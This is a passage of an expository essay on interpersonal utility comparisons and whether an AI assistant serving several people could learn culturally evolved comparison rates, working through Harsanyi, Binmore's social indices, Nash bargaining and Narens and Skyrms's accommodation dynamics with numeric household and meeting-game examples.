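# Whether an AI serving many people could learn or adopt culturally evolved rates for comparing their interests

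## Why a shared objective needs a rate between people

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgment of how much one person's gain or loss amounts to beside another's. Economists have argued about such comparisons since the 1930s, because a policy that helps some people at the expense of others seems to depend on one, but they have never agreed on how to make them. An AI system that acts for several people at once faces the same problem. If it tries to increase a single measure for all of them, called a shared objective, that measure must set a rate at which one person's gain offsets another's loss. The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that societies already have such rates, which cultural evolution produced and people apply without noticing. One everyday example in *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) is deciding whose turn it is to wash the dishes. If Binmore is right, an AI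 could perhaps learn the rates from what people judge fair.

Suppose a household assistant has to decide which of two flatmates, Mira or Tom, will clean the bathroom on Saturday. Each would prefer that the other do it, but would rather do it than leave the room dirty. The assistant knows both people's preferences completely, including what Mira would give up to avoid the job, which chores Tom would swap for it, and which gambles either of them would take. It can work out that one of them should clean but not which one, because every fact it has compares one person's options with that same person's other options.

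### Utility and its arbitrary unit

Economists use "utility" to mean a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. In the 1940s, the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers from a person's choices among gambles, provided the choices are consistent. For Mira and Tom, we can set the dirty bathroom at 0 and "the other one cleans" at 1. We then offer Mira a gamble in which Tom cleans with some probability and otherwise nobody does, and find the probability at which she likes the gamble exactly as much as cleaning the room herself. If that probability is 70 per cent for Mira, and 40 per cent for Tom in the equivalent gamble, cleaning has a utility of 0.7 for her and 0.4 for him.

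The economist John Harsanyi explained in an encyclopedia entry, Harsanyi (2008), *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that differences on one person's scale correspond to choices that person would make. Mira's step from a dirty bathroom to cleaning it herself (0.7) is larger than her step from cleaning it herself to having Tom clean it (0.3). This means exactly that she would rather clean it for certain than toss a coin to decide whether Tom cleans it or nobody does.

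But the 0 and the 1 were stipulations. Add a constant to all of Mira's numbers, or multiply them all by the same positive factor, and they describe exactly the same choices. Here is what happens to a utilitarian sum when her numbers triple:

| | Mira | Tom | Sum | Mira, tripled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira cleans | 0.7 | 1 | **1.7** | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Tom cleans | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3 | **3.4** |
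| Nobody cleans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original numbers Mira should clean, and on the tripled ones Tom should, although nothing about Mira has changed. The answer switches at a factor of 2 because cleaning lowers Mira's utility by 0.3 of her units and Tom's by 0.6 of his. Who should clean therefore depends on whether one of her units counts for more or less than two of his. A comparison rate specifies how many units of one person's utility to treat as equal to one unit of another's. The choice of zero doesn't matter here, since adding 10 to Mira's numbers raises both sums by 10. Harsanyi accordingly notes that utilitarians need to compare utility differences across people, but not utility levels. John Rawls's maximin principle does require comparing levels, because it judges a society by its worst-off members.

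The philosopher Christian List gives a general test in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002). A comparison between people is meaningful only if it stays true under every rescaling that the available information permits. Comparisons of Mira's and Tom's units fail this test if their scales can be stretched separately, but pass if both scales must be stretched by the same factor. A comparison rate ties the two scales together in this way.

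### Harsanyi's empathetic comparison

Harsanyi thought that people supply the rate themselves, by imagining life in another person's position with that person's tastes. He called this "imaginative empathy" (quoted in Adler 2014, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*). It produces empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. These differ from sympathy, because someone can have a view on whether it is worse to be Mira with a sponge or Tom with a sponge without caring about either of them.

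Suppose a neighbour, Ada, has consistent preferences over gambles about being Mira or being Tom, and defers to their tastes, as Harsanyi required. When she imagines being Mira, she ranks gambles the way Mira does, so her utility for being Mira must be a + b × (Mira's utility), where a and b set the zero and unit of Ada's scale. Her utility for being Tom is likewise c + d × (Tom's utility). The ratio b/d is a comparison rate, the number of units of Tom's utility that Ada treats as equal to one unit of Mira's.

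We can find the rate by asking Ada who should do the cleaning if she had an even chance of turning out to be either housemate. Switching the cleaning from Mira to Tom makes being Mira better by 0.3b and being Tom worse by 0.6d. If Ada does not mind which of them cleans, then b = 2d, so one of Mira's units counts as much as two of Tom's. Harsanyi (1955) argued in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that an impartial person, with an equal chance of being anyone, would maximise average utility. Rawls later gave the name "original position" to an imagined negotiation in which nobody knows which person they will turn out to be.

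But this rate is Ada's own. Another neighbour could defer to both housemates' tastes just as faithfully and arrive at a rate of 1, or 5. Harsanyi addresses this in the 2008 entry by assuming that the same function determines everybody's utility from their position and a list of psychological characteristics, which are the product of genes, education and experience. People in the same position can then differ in utility only because their characteristics differ. There is therefore one correct set of comparisons, and when Ada and her neighbour disagree, at least one of them has estimated the function badly. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about this function and should expect significant errors, particularly about people from a very different culture, but he denies that the risk of error makes the comparisons meaningless. According to Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal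 utility comparisons*, Harsanyi defended the underlying assumption of similarity between people as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available.

Simplicity is a weak reason here. Two versions of the function that differ only in the size of Mira's unit predict the same choices from Mira, so no one can learn from her choices which version is true. Adler uses the name "Convergence" for the premise that everyone's empathetic preferences agree, sees no particular reason to believe it, and judges Harsanyi's argument for it flawed. Without agreement there is still a weighted sum, but the weights depend on who is doing the imagining. The economist Philippe Mongin finds that this dependence makes versions of the argument fall short of utilitarianism.

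Whether an assistant can average the neighbours' rates depends on how much information their comparisons carry. *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995) identifies the procedures that can turn conflicting sets of comparisons into one set under some mild conditions. If the comparisons carry information only about levels and differences, every such procedure is dictatorial, meaning that it adopts one person's comparisons and ignores everyone else's. Richer, ratio-scale comparisons can be blended, but only by multiplying people's figures together, each raised to a fixed power. So when people disagree about rates, somebody has to decide whose comparisons count, or how heavily, before an AI can combine them.

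### Three rules for choosing

Whether an AI needs a rate depends on how it chooses. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* reproduces a game of Binmore's that distinguishes the main methods of choosing. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, which they value differently. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2, and this pair of no-agreement payoffs is called the status quo point. Four of the places matter here, all on the feasible frontier, where neither can gain without the other losing.

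| Place | Adam | Eve | Sum | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 50 | 12 | 32 | 384 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 54 | 24 | 24 | 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 56 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 36 | 16 | 576 |

Write xA and xE for the two utilities and sA and sE for the status quo. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, adds a social index for each person, wA and wE, which stands for that person's standing in a fairness judgment. Only the ratio of the two indices matters. The rules are then:

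- The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950, maximises (xA − sA) × (xE − sE). It leads to place 7.
- The weighted utilitarian rule maximises xA/wA + xE/wE. With equal indices it leads to place 8.
- The proportional rule takes the best outcome at which (xA − sA)/wA = (xE − sE)/wE. With equal indices it leads to place 6. Binmore calls this rule egalitarian, though with unequal indices the gains can be very unequal.

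Halving all of Adam's numbers, including the 4 he gets if they miss each other, moves the largest sum from place 8 to place 3. The gains, which were equal at place 6, now come closest to equality at place 8, with 18 for Adam and 16 for Eve. The Nash choice stays at place 7 because halving Adam's numbers halves every product. As Rachmilevitch (2012) describes in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Nash's solution treats utilities as numbers that can't be compared across people, while the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions require that they can be.

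A large index helps its holder under the proportional rule, where it entitles them to a bigger gain, but hurts them under the weighted utilitarian rule, where it shrinks what their utility adds to the total. (Ślepowroński multiplies by the indices where Binmore divides, which reverses both effects.) A learned index is therefore useless or even harmful to a system that assumes the wrong rule.

An AI could avoid rates by adopting the Nash solution, but its choices would then depend on people's bargaining power. Binmore describes the solution as a prediction of what rational people would agree to face to face, using whatever bargaining power they have. That power enters through the status quo point. If Eve gets 16 instead of 2 from a missed meeting, the Nash choice moves from place 7 to place 5, where she gets 30 instead of 22. In the flat, if disagreement leads to a dirty bathroom, the Nash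 solution has Mira cleaning every Saturday, because Tom is more willing to live with the dirt. That may accurately predict how their argument would end, but few people would want it from an assistant that is supposed to be working for both of them.

### Doing without a learned rate

A popular shortcut is to score each person's worst option 0 and their best 1, then add up the scores. The chore table began with these numbers. List cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman for the view that this scaling is warranted if utility means only the satisfaction of preferences, but that utility in that sense is not what utilitarian welfare economics needs. The scaling stipulates a rate between people, so someone whose options range from mildly pleasant to mildly dull gets the same span as someone who faces ruin.

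It also makes the rate depend on which options are listed. Suppose the assistant adds the option of getting a dog. Tom is severely allergic to dogs, and Mira ranks getting one somewhere between her best and worst outcomes. The dog becomes Tom's 0, which leaves his other outcomes close together at 0.75 for the dirty bathroom, 0.85 for cleaning it himself and 1 for Mira cleaning it. Having Tom clean now sums to 1.85, against 1.7 for Mira, so the chore passes to Tom because of an option that nobody will choose. AI designers have met this problem too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes that a system learn human values statistically, and includes a section on normalising utility values.

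Using only rankings avoids the need for units but settles very little. Mira and Tom each most prefer that the other clean the bathroom, then that they clean it themselves, then that nobody does. Their rankings rule out leaving it dirty, but don't determine who should clean it. Pivato (2009) writes in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that without comparisons between people, all efficient outcomes are equally desirable socially. More generally, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that when there are three or more options, no procedure turns individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few minimal conditions, one of which is that no single person's ranking always prevails. List points out that the theorem no longer applies once utilities are comparable between people.

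Most flatmates would take turns, which implies a rate between them even though it feels like a way to avoid comparing anybody. If Mira and Tom alternate, their average gains over the dirty bathroom are 0.85 and 0.7. The proportional rule gives the same outcome when their indices are in the ratio 0.85 to 0.7. Someone who looked only at the rota could work out that ratio, even if neither Mira nor Tom had ever thought of it.

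### What a learned number might be

Suppose an assistant studies how thousands of households decide who cleans, and infers that in a flat like this one, one of Mira's units counts as much as three of Tom's. At that rate, Tom should clean. What has the assistant found out?

It may have found a measure of how much the two of them feel or want, in which case Mira minds the job more than the gambles could show. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, which could serve as a common unit. On this reading the number is true or false, and better evidence about feelings could correct it. The relation between von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities and such a measure is disputed. Arrow and Rawls objected that these utilities express attitudes to gambling,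 which have no moral significance. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had never connected them to well-being, and Greaves answers that charge in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

The number could just as well reflect what each person deserves. Perhaps Tom made the mess, or Mira cleaned on the last three Saturdays. Binmore summarizes psychologists' research on fairness as finding that people share a surplus in proportion to each person's "worth", which can mean status, merit, effort or need depending on the context. There is no reason to expect a rate set this way for cleaning bathrooms to apply to allocating hospital beds, and measuring people's feelings would not correct it.

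The rate may instead reflect bargaining power. Mira holds the lease, and Tom would have trouble finding another room. Binmore expects perceptions of worth to drift until the fair outcome coincides with the Nash bargain, so that the indices come to reflect how well each person would do without an agreement. In the meeting game, that drift would end with indices of 3 to 2, the ratio of the gains at place 7. A system that fitted the proportional rule to what Adam and Eve sincerely call fair would recover 3 to 2, but the data would contain no sign that their fallback positions had produced it.

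A rate of three to one could reflect any of these, and what an AI ought to do with it depends on which. If the rate measures wants, a utilitarian sum can use it. If it expresses desert, it may hold only for the circumstances people were judging. If it records power, an assistant that applies it will give Mira the advantage of the lease every Saturday and present the result as fair. The evidence from experiments, taxes and moral surveys therefore has to show whether people share rates stable enough for an AI to learn, and whether those rates reflect wants, desert or power.

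## Binmore's theory of where comparison rates come from

Binmore thinks comparison rates exist because people need to agree on things without arguing. A group living together could settle into any of a huge number of stable arrangements, and fairness norms determine which one. He believes the procedure behind these norms is the same in every society, but it needs a rate for comparing people's interests. Each culture has its own rate, which people learn by copying those around them.

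### Many arrangements would work

The theory starts from the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own actions. (This is different from the Nash bargaining solution.) Binmore argues that if no outside authority enforces people's agreements, only equilibria last, because under any other arrangement somebody has a reason to cheat.

In one of Binmore's examples, Adam and Eve choose each evening between a boxing match and the ballet. They get nothing if they go to different places. If both go to the boxing, Adam gets 2 and Eve gets 1, and at the ballet these are reversed. If they expect to keep doing this indefinitely, they can alternate and average 1½ each. Neither has a reason to break the pattern, since the other could respond by going to their own favourite every night, which would leave the cheat with 1. Going to the boxing two nights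 out of three and the ballet on the third is also stable, for the same reason, and gives Adam 5/3 and Eve 4/3. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If people are patient, expect to keep dealing with one another and can see what the others do, they can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them.

In the meeting game, eight of the ten places are better for both Adam and Eve than missing each other. If they meet every week, any of the eight could become their habit, and they would disagree about which it should be. A leader could decide for them. Binmore holds that our foraging ancestors had no leaders, and that fairness evolved as another way to choose.

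This first step has drawn heavy criticism. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable when several people are involved, so a group that is pushed away from one may not return to it. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, points out that foragers had many chances to cheat unseen, for example by eating some of the honey they found and hiding the rest. He argues that if people watched each other closely enough to enforce any deal, they could simply have bargained, and anyone with a taste for fairness would have lost out to harder bargainers. If they did not watch that closely, many of the deals would have collapsed.

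Seabright resolves the dilemma by proposing that people evolved a tendency to return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so doesn't benefit them, and that even a little of this tendency has a large effect. I find it hard to see how Binmore can resolve the dilemma without conceding something similar.

If Seabright is right, an AI studying people's fairness judgments would find that they partly reflect concern for others, which Binmore's account mostly leaves out of dealings with strangers.

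### A procedure that began as insurance

In Binmore's theory, the shared procedure for judging fairness is the original position, and people call a division fair when it is the deal they would have struck there. He traces this to food sharing, which he compares with the behaviour of vampire bats. A bat is likely to die if it goes sixty hours without blood. A hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which is much more likely to help if the beggar has helped it before, even when the two are unrelated.

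Two foragers who share on bad days in effect insure each other. When they agree on terms, neither knows who will come home empty-handed, so each has to consider both possibilities. Bargaining in the original position adds one more step, because each must also imagine turning out to be the other person. Binmore thinks this is a small step, since a person already wants different things when tired and hungry than when well fed.

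The extra step also makes a rate necessary. A forager comparing a good day with a bad one needs only their own scale, but someone comparing being Adam at place 7 with being Eve at place 7 has to connect Adam's scale to Eve's.

### Cousins, then strangers

Binmore looks for the first rates inside the family. The biologist William Hamilton proposed what is now called Hamilton's rule, that evolution should lead animals to care about relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. Relatedness here is the probability that a new gene in one relative's body is also in the other's, which is a half for siblings, a quarter for a grandparent and grandchild, and an eighth for full cousins. If Eve is Adam's cousin, he should give up one unit of his own fitness only when it brings her more than eight. This is a comparison rate, and biology can set it because fitness is measured in the same unit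 for everybody.

No such number exists for strangers. Binmore guesses that people began to deal with outsiders by treating them as relatives, sometimes by mistake. Most of these mistakes hurt the people who make them and die out. But occasionally two people who behave as if they were family reach an arrangement that is also stable between strangers. Clans also took in outsiders by marriage or adoption, and then had to settle how close a relative each newcomer counted as.

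The step from kinship to comparison rates is the most speculative part of Binmore's theory. Utility, unlike fitness, has no common unit, so culture has to supply the unit as well as the degree of closeness. Kinship may explain why people give any weight to one another's interests, but it does little to explain why a particular weight should be 2 and not 5.

Binmore relies on imitation for that. People copy social indices, without reflection, from those they admire or respect. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, uses a game to show how learning can sustain a fairness norm even if nobody understands it. One player proposes splitting four euros either equally or three to one in their own favour, and the other can refuse the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. Suppose nine people in ten follow the norm of offering half and refusing less. If a proposer turns greedy, their average payoff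 falls from two euros to 30 cents. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains only ten cents on average. Proposers therefore learn not to be greedy much faster than responders learn to accept low offers, and the norm can last for a long time. Because the example concerns an equal split of money, it supports the idea that learned norms persist, but not the more specific idea that people hold social indices.

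Binmore compares the result to language, which has the same deep structure everywhere but differs locally. He expects indices to vary between cultures, and between contexts within a culture, but to respond in the same direction everywhere to need, ability, effort and status. According to Le Pargneux's summary in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), a person's index rises with need and ability and falls with effort and status.

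Binmore's evidence for the common structure is that hunter-gatherer societies from Greenland to the Kalahari shared food on very equal terms and tolerated no bosses. Ślepowroński replies that these groups mostly live in harsh places, eat what they get within days, and vary more than Binmore's summary suggests. People would also share meat equally if they just followed a rule of equal division, without imagining any bargaining.

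### How the indices settle

Binmore thinks everyday fairness follows the proportional rule, mainly because psychologists' experiments on sharing fit it. But the formula, (xA − sA)/wA = (xE − sE)/wE, can't be applied until wA and wE have values.

Binmore expects the social indices to settle as perceptions of worth drift, bringing the fair outcome into line with the Nash bargain. This probably happens because people copy whoever is doing well, so a way of judging worth spreads as long as it gets its holders more than they would otherwise have. When the drift stops, the ratio of Eve's index to Adam's, wE/wA, equals the ratio of their gains at the Nash outcome. On a graph with Adam's utility on the horizontal axis and Eve's on the vertical, this is the slope of the line from the status quo to that outcome.

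The meeting game shows how this works. For each of the six middle places, the table gives the product of the two gains at two status quo points.

| Place | Adam | Eve | Product, status quo (4, 2) | Product, status quo (4, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 384 | 288 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 450 | 330 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 504 | 360 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 576 | **384** |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | **600** | 360 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 576 | 288 |

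With the original status quo of (4, 2), the Nash outcome is place 7, where the gains are 30 and 20. So if Binmore is right, indices that start out equal will drift until wE/wA = 20/30 = 2/3.

Now suppose Eve makes a friend who keeps her company whenever Adam doesn't turn up, so that a missed meeting is worth 10 to her. The Nash solution moves to place 6, where she gets 26 instead of 22. But Adam's gain is now 24 and Eve's is 16, so the ratio is still 2/3.

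The ratio stays the same because places 3 to 8 lie on one straight line. Along that line, Adam can gain three units only if Eve loses two, so twice his gain plus three times hers is constant. With the first status quo, this total is 120. The product of their gains is largest when twice his gain and three times hers are equal, at 60 each, so Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20. With the second status quo, the total is 96, so the gains are 24 and 16. Outside options determine where on the line Adam and Eve end up, while the slope of the line determines their indices. An assistant that learned the ratio would therefore have learned the rate at which the available meeting places allow Adam and Eve to trade utility, but nothing about who needs more.

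Outside options do affect the indices where the frontier bends. Beyond place 8, Adam can gain four more units only if Eve loses ten. Suppose Eve still gets 2 from a missed meeting but Adam now gets 30. The Nash solution is place 8, where Adam gains 10 and Eve gains 16, so the ratio of Adam's index to Eve's is now 5 to 8. Adam ends up with 40 instead of 34, but his index has gone down. On a frontier that bends outwards like this one, improving someone's fallback can lower their relative index but never raise it. This fits the pattern in Le Pargneux's summary, where status raises what a person gets without an agreement and lowers their index.

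An AI would therefore be mistaken to treat a large index as a sign of power. In the flat, Mira's lease improves her fallback but need not raise her index. Power can still affect the indices because it helps determine which outcomes are possible, as Binmore notes in a passage that Ślepowroński quotes.

The example also shows that an observer cannot infer the indices from a choice alone. If Adam and Eve meet at place 6, they may have equal indices and a status quo of (4, 2), or indices of 3 to 2 and a status quo of (4, 10). To tell which, an AI would have to know what each gets when they miss each other, which they may never mention.

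Once the indices have stopped drifting, they make no difference in the situation that shaped them, because plain bargaining would produce the same outcome. They matter when something changes, such as when a new technology makes better arrangements possible, and people apply their old sense of fairness to the new options. A learned rate would also be most useful to an AI then, but it would still reflect the options available before the change.

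### The same index under two rules

Suppose an AI recovers the ratio of 3 to 2 from people who follow the proportional rule, then uses it in a weighted sum, the more familiar way to build a shared objective. The sum, xA/3 + xE/2, is the same at every place from 3 to 8, so the AI has no basis for choosing between Eve's favourite of those places and Adam's. The next table shows what happens as Adam's index rises.

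| Adam's index : Eve's index | Proportional rule | Weighted utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | Place 6: Adam 28, Eve 26 | Place 8: Adam 40, Eve 18 |
| 3 : 2 | Place 7: Adam 34, Eve 22 | Places 3 to 8 tie |
| 9 : 4 | Place 8: Adam 40, Eve 18 | Place 3: Adam 16, Eve 34 |

Adam goes from 28 to 40 under the proportional rule, but from 40 to 16 under the utilitarian rule. If people come to think that Adam deserves more, and the AI updates his index correctly but uses the utilitarian rule instead of the proportional one, he will lose more than half of what he had.

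Family rates go wrong in the same way. Adam values his cousin Eve's fitness by adding an eighth of it to his own. When indices are used as divisors, that weight of an eighth becomes an index of 8 for Eve, and Adam's index is 1. The proportional rule then gives Eve eight times Adam's gain.

Inverting the ratio doesn't solve the problem. In the meeting game, multiplying Adam's utility by 3 and Eve's by 2 leads to place 8, not place 7. Weights that make a sum agree with the proportional rule depend on the slope of the frontier, so they would have to change with every new set of options. Testing on familiar cases might not expose the error, because at a Nash outcome, the indices that satisfy the proportional rule also put that outcome among those with the largest weighted sum. Both formulas would then fit what people do in settled situations and give different results only in new ones.

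### Does an AI enforce the deal?

Binmore argues that people should end up with the utilitarian rule if someone can hold them to an agreement, and with the proportional rule if no one can. A simplified version of the argument uses the meeting game with equal indices. Behind the veil, where nobody knows who they will be, place 8 offers the best average gain, 26, against 24 at place 6. If an outside authority will enforce the deal, both parties should choose place 8, the utilitarian option. But once they learn who they are, whoever turns out to be Eve gains only 16 and would rather toss the coin again. If nothing prevents her from demanding this, the deal fails. Place 6, the proportional option, survives because both parties gain 24, so another toss would not help either of them.

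A household assistant that only suggests a rota is in the second situation. Mira and Tom can ignore its suggestion, so it should suggest a rota that neither will want to renegotiate. An AI that controls a shared budget or assigns hospital appointments can impose its decisions, which puts it closer to the enforcer. Binmore says that a government would have reason to act on utilitarian grounds if it were an all-powerful, benign agent of the people, but that this argument fails once its officials have interests of their own. The same condition ought to apply to an AI, whose developer or owner may have a stake in the outcome.

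The distinction between outside enforcement and self-policing is unclear even in Binmore's own work. In the 2006 paper he counts strong peer pressure as outside enforcement, but in the lecture he includes mockery and ostracism among the ways foragers police themselves. An AI that only publishes who skipped the cleaning could count as either.

On Binmore's theory, the norms that an AI with real control can observe mostly come from people who police themselves, so the indices in those norms are suited to the proportional rule. But the AI's position as enforcer would call for the utilitarian rule, in which those indices have the opposite effect.

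### Fairness without comparison

In a discussion printed with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that people use indices at all. He considers two drivers who meet at a crossroads, one going straight on and the other turning across the first one's path. In his experience, the driver who arrives first has priority, and when there are queues on both roads the drivers take turns. He follows the rule because he expects others to, and he resents people who break it because they harm him. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many other settings. None of this requires anyone to compare utilities or imagine being the other driver.

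In his reply to Sugden, Binmore agrees that norms usually emerge through slow cultural evolution that is hard to model. But he thinks fairness norms are special, and that Rawls and Harsanyi found something real about how they work. Sugden also objects that Binmore explains ordinary morality with the reasoning of ideally rational agents. Binmore answers that a Nash equilibrium can describe either what rational players would do or where an evolutionary process settles, and that moving between the two readings is speculative but worth the risk.

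Andreozzi's example of a shopkeeper helps explain this defence. The shopkeeper hands over a child's sweets because he sincerely thinks it is the right thing to do. The norm survives because shopkeepers who cheated would lose more in reputation than they gained. In the same way, drivers could follow a rule that looks like a bargain without ever having bargained, even in their heads.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody does the calculation, but a weaker answer to the crossroads example. If drivers were unconsciously using the original position, the one who stood to lose more by waiting should tend to go first, whereas a rule based on arrival ignores what either driver stands to lose.

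An AI could easily miss the difference. Suppose that waiting is equally annoying for everyone, and that drivers on the north road arrive first 60 per cent of the time. A program that fits the proportional rule to their behaviour will produce indices of 3 to 2 in favour of the north road. If the council then retimes a traffic light further up, so that the south road's drivers usually arrive first, the ratio will flip, although nobody has changed their mind about anyone's worth. The proportional rule can fit the drivers' behaviour perfectly even if none of them use it. A better test is to vary what is at stake for each driver while keeping the order of arrival the same, and see whether their behaviour changes.

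### Shares that come from choosing partners

Unequal shares can also arise without an imagined bargain or a convention like the one at the crossroads. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) simulated 500 individuals who meet at random, produce a resource in pairs and divide it. Some produce one unit and others two. In each meeting, one individual sets the division, and the other, who knows the offer in advance, accepts it or goes back to looking for a partner. Individuals inherit the shares they offer and the smallest shares they will accept, and those who collect more resources have more offspring. At the start, everyone offers nothing and accepts any share.

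When finding a new partner is easy, shares evolve to match contributions. Less productive individuals end up offering 66 per cent of the product to more productive partners, who offer them 33 per cent, and equals offer each other half. If finding a new partner is slow, however, those who set the division keep most of the product whatever their partner contributes. The proportional pattern also appeared when productivity varied continuously and each simulated individual used small neural networks to decide what to offer and accept.

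The mechanism is opportunity cost. Two highly productive individuals make four units together, or two each on average, so neither will work with a less productive partner for less than two of the three units that pair would make. The less productive partner can get one unit by working with someone similar, and so has no reason to offer more than two. Debove and colleagues present this as an answer to a question that the economist Ehud Kalai left open in 1977. Kalai showed why bargainers might keep their gains in fixed proportions, but said it was harder to find what the proportions should be.

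The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's reputation without error, and it leaves out families and camps, which would limit the choice of partners. It also can't show whether the resulting sense of fairness is genetic or cultural, since the same equations could describe either. Hunter-gatherers often share meat in ways that don't match contributions, though the researchers suggest that good hunters may be rewarded later in other forms.

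Still, the model produces stable unequal shares without anybody comparing utilities, because the individuals divide only a physical product. Le Pargneux reviews more recent work in this tradition, which proposes that the moral sense evolved to find a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution in each interaction. If so, people's minds may not use the comparison rate that an AI would be looking for behind their judgments. Gintis rejects that proposal too, because he does not believe that moral rules are solutions to the Nash bargaining problem.

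If an AI fitted the proportional rule to Debove's population, its answer would depend on how it defined the status quo. If it assumed that partners who fail to agree get nothing, it would find indices of 2 to 1, the ratio of what they produce. If it counted what each could earn with somebody else, the status quo would be two units for one partner and one unit for the other. These add up to the three units they make together, so there would be no gains to divide and the AI could not learn an index.

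## Comparison rates as conventions: two models

As two people get to know each other, they increasingly agree about which of them wants something more. The economist I. M. D. Little considered such judgments statements of fact, based on how people look, talk and behave. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, replied that the growing agreement would look the same even if there were no fact to agree about.

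Their argument starts with Adam, who has his own utility function and a rough model of Eve's. Suppose he picks any model that ranks her outcomes correctly. He tells her every comparison it implies between his outcomes and hers, and she adopts them all. They now agree completely. But if Adam had first doubled all of Eve's numbers, they would have agreed just as completely on different comparisons. We could ask them harder questions, such as which of two plans would benefit the pair more. If they answer by adding the two utilities, this narrows down the possible models but doesn't determine the size of Eve's unit.

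If this is right, an AI that learned a couple's rate would know a fact about the couple, but not whose desires are stronger. Two later models describe how such rates could form, one through conversation and the other through a society's stories.

### How a couple settles on a rate

In Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, Adam and Eve each have empathetic preferences, so Adam's utility function u covers being Eve as well as being himself. His tradeoff constant is

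a = [u(Eve's best) − u(Eve's worst)] / [u(Adam's best) − u(Adam's worst)].

This is how large Eve's whole range of outcomes looks to him compared with his own. Changing the unit of u makes no difference because the unit cancels. Eve has a constant e for the same ratio, derived from her own empathetic preferences. A constant of 1 treats the two ranges as equal, as does scoring everybody's outcomes from 0 to 1.

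Suppose Adam starts at 1 and Eve at 3, and washing the dishes costs Adam half of his range and Eve a quarter of hers. By Adam's reckoning, Eve loses 0.25 where he would lose 0.5, so she should wash up. By Eve's reckoning, her loss is worth 0.75 of Adam's range, so he should. Both are trying to be considerate, and the dishes stay in the sink. (The opposite can happen too, when each thinks the other minds more and both insist on washing up.)

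Narens and Skyrms assume that people of good will react to such a disagreement by moving closer together. For example, Adam might close 1/8 of the gap between their constants in each round, and Eve might close 2/8.

| Round | Adam | Eve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.19 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.99 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.68 | 0.02 |

They settle at about 1.67, which is nearer to Adam's starting point because he yields less. At that rate Eve's loss is worth 0.42 of Adam's range, so she does the dishes. If Adam had closed 2/8 of the gap each time and Eve 1/8, they would have settled at 2.33 and he would do the dishes, even though each would dislike the job as much as before.

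The result even depends on which way round they state the rate. They could just as well discuss how many of Eve's units equal one of Adam's, in which case he starts at 1 and she starts at 1/3. If they yield in the same proportions as in the table, they end up at 7/9, which is a rate of 1.29 in the original terms.

Narens and Skyrms prove that a couple will reach agreement under much looser conditions than these fixed fractions. They define an accommodation function f, which maps the gap d in one round to the gap in the next. In the table, f(d) = 5d/8. They require only that f is continuous, that f(0) = 0, and that f(d) is less than d for every d above zero. These conditions allow people to be stubborn at first and generous later, or the reverse.

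The gap shrinks every round and can't go below zero, so it must approach some value. Suppose that value were 0.5. A gap of exactly 0.5 would shrink to something smaller, say 0.4, and because f is continuous, a gap just above 0.5 would also shrink to about 0.4. So once the gap got close enough to 0.5, the next round would take it below 0.5, which means it couldn't have been approaching 0.5. The same reasoning applies to every value except zero, so the gap must approach zero. Without continuity, a couple's gap could run 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, always shrinking but never falling below 1.

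The theorem is less impressive than it may sound because it assumes that every disagreement gets smaller. Narens and Skyrms expect that the couple may never agree if one partner exploits the other's good will. The more interesting result is that Adam and Eve can end up anywhere between their starting points, depending on how each moves. Binmore's theory at least ties the rate to the available bargains. Narens and Skyrms use no social indices, and their couple can't reopen the deal behind a veil of ignorance, so the rate is wherever the two stopped adjusting.

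An AI could still learn the rate. If it used 1.67 to decide who does the vacuuming, Adam and Eve would probably both accept the decision. But the rate mostly shows who gives way more easily. That isn't a measure of what either of them wants or deserves, and it only sometimes reflects power. Timing also matters, because after two rounds an AI that asked only Adam would learn a rate of 1.41, and one that asked only Eve would learn 2.19.

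### When a third person arrives

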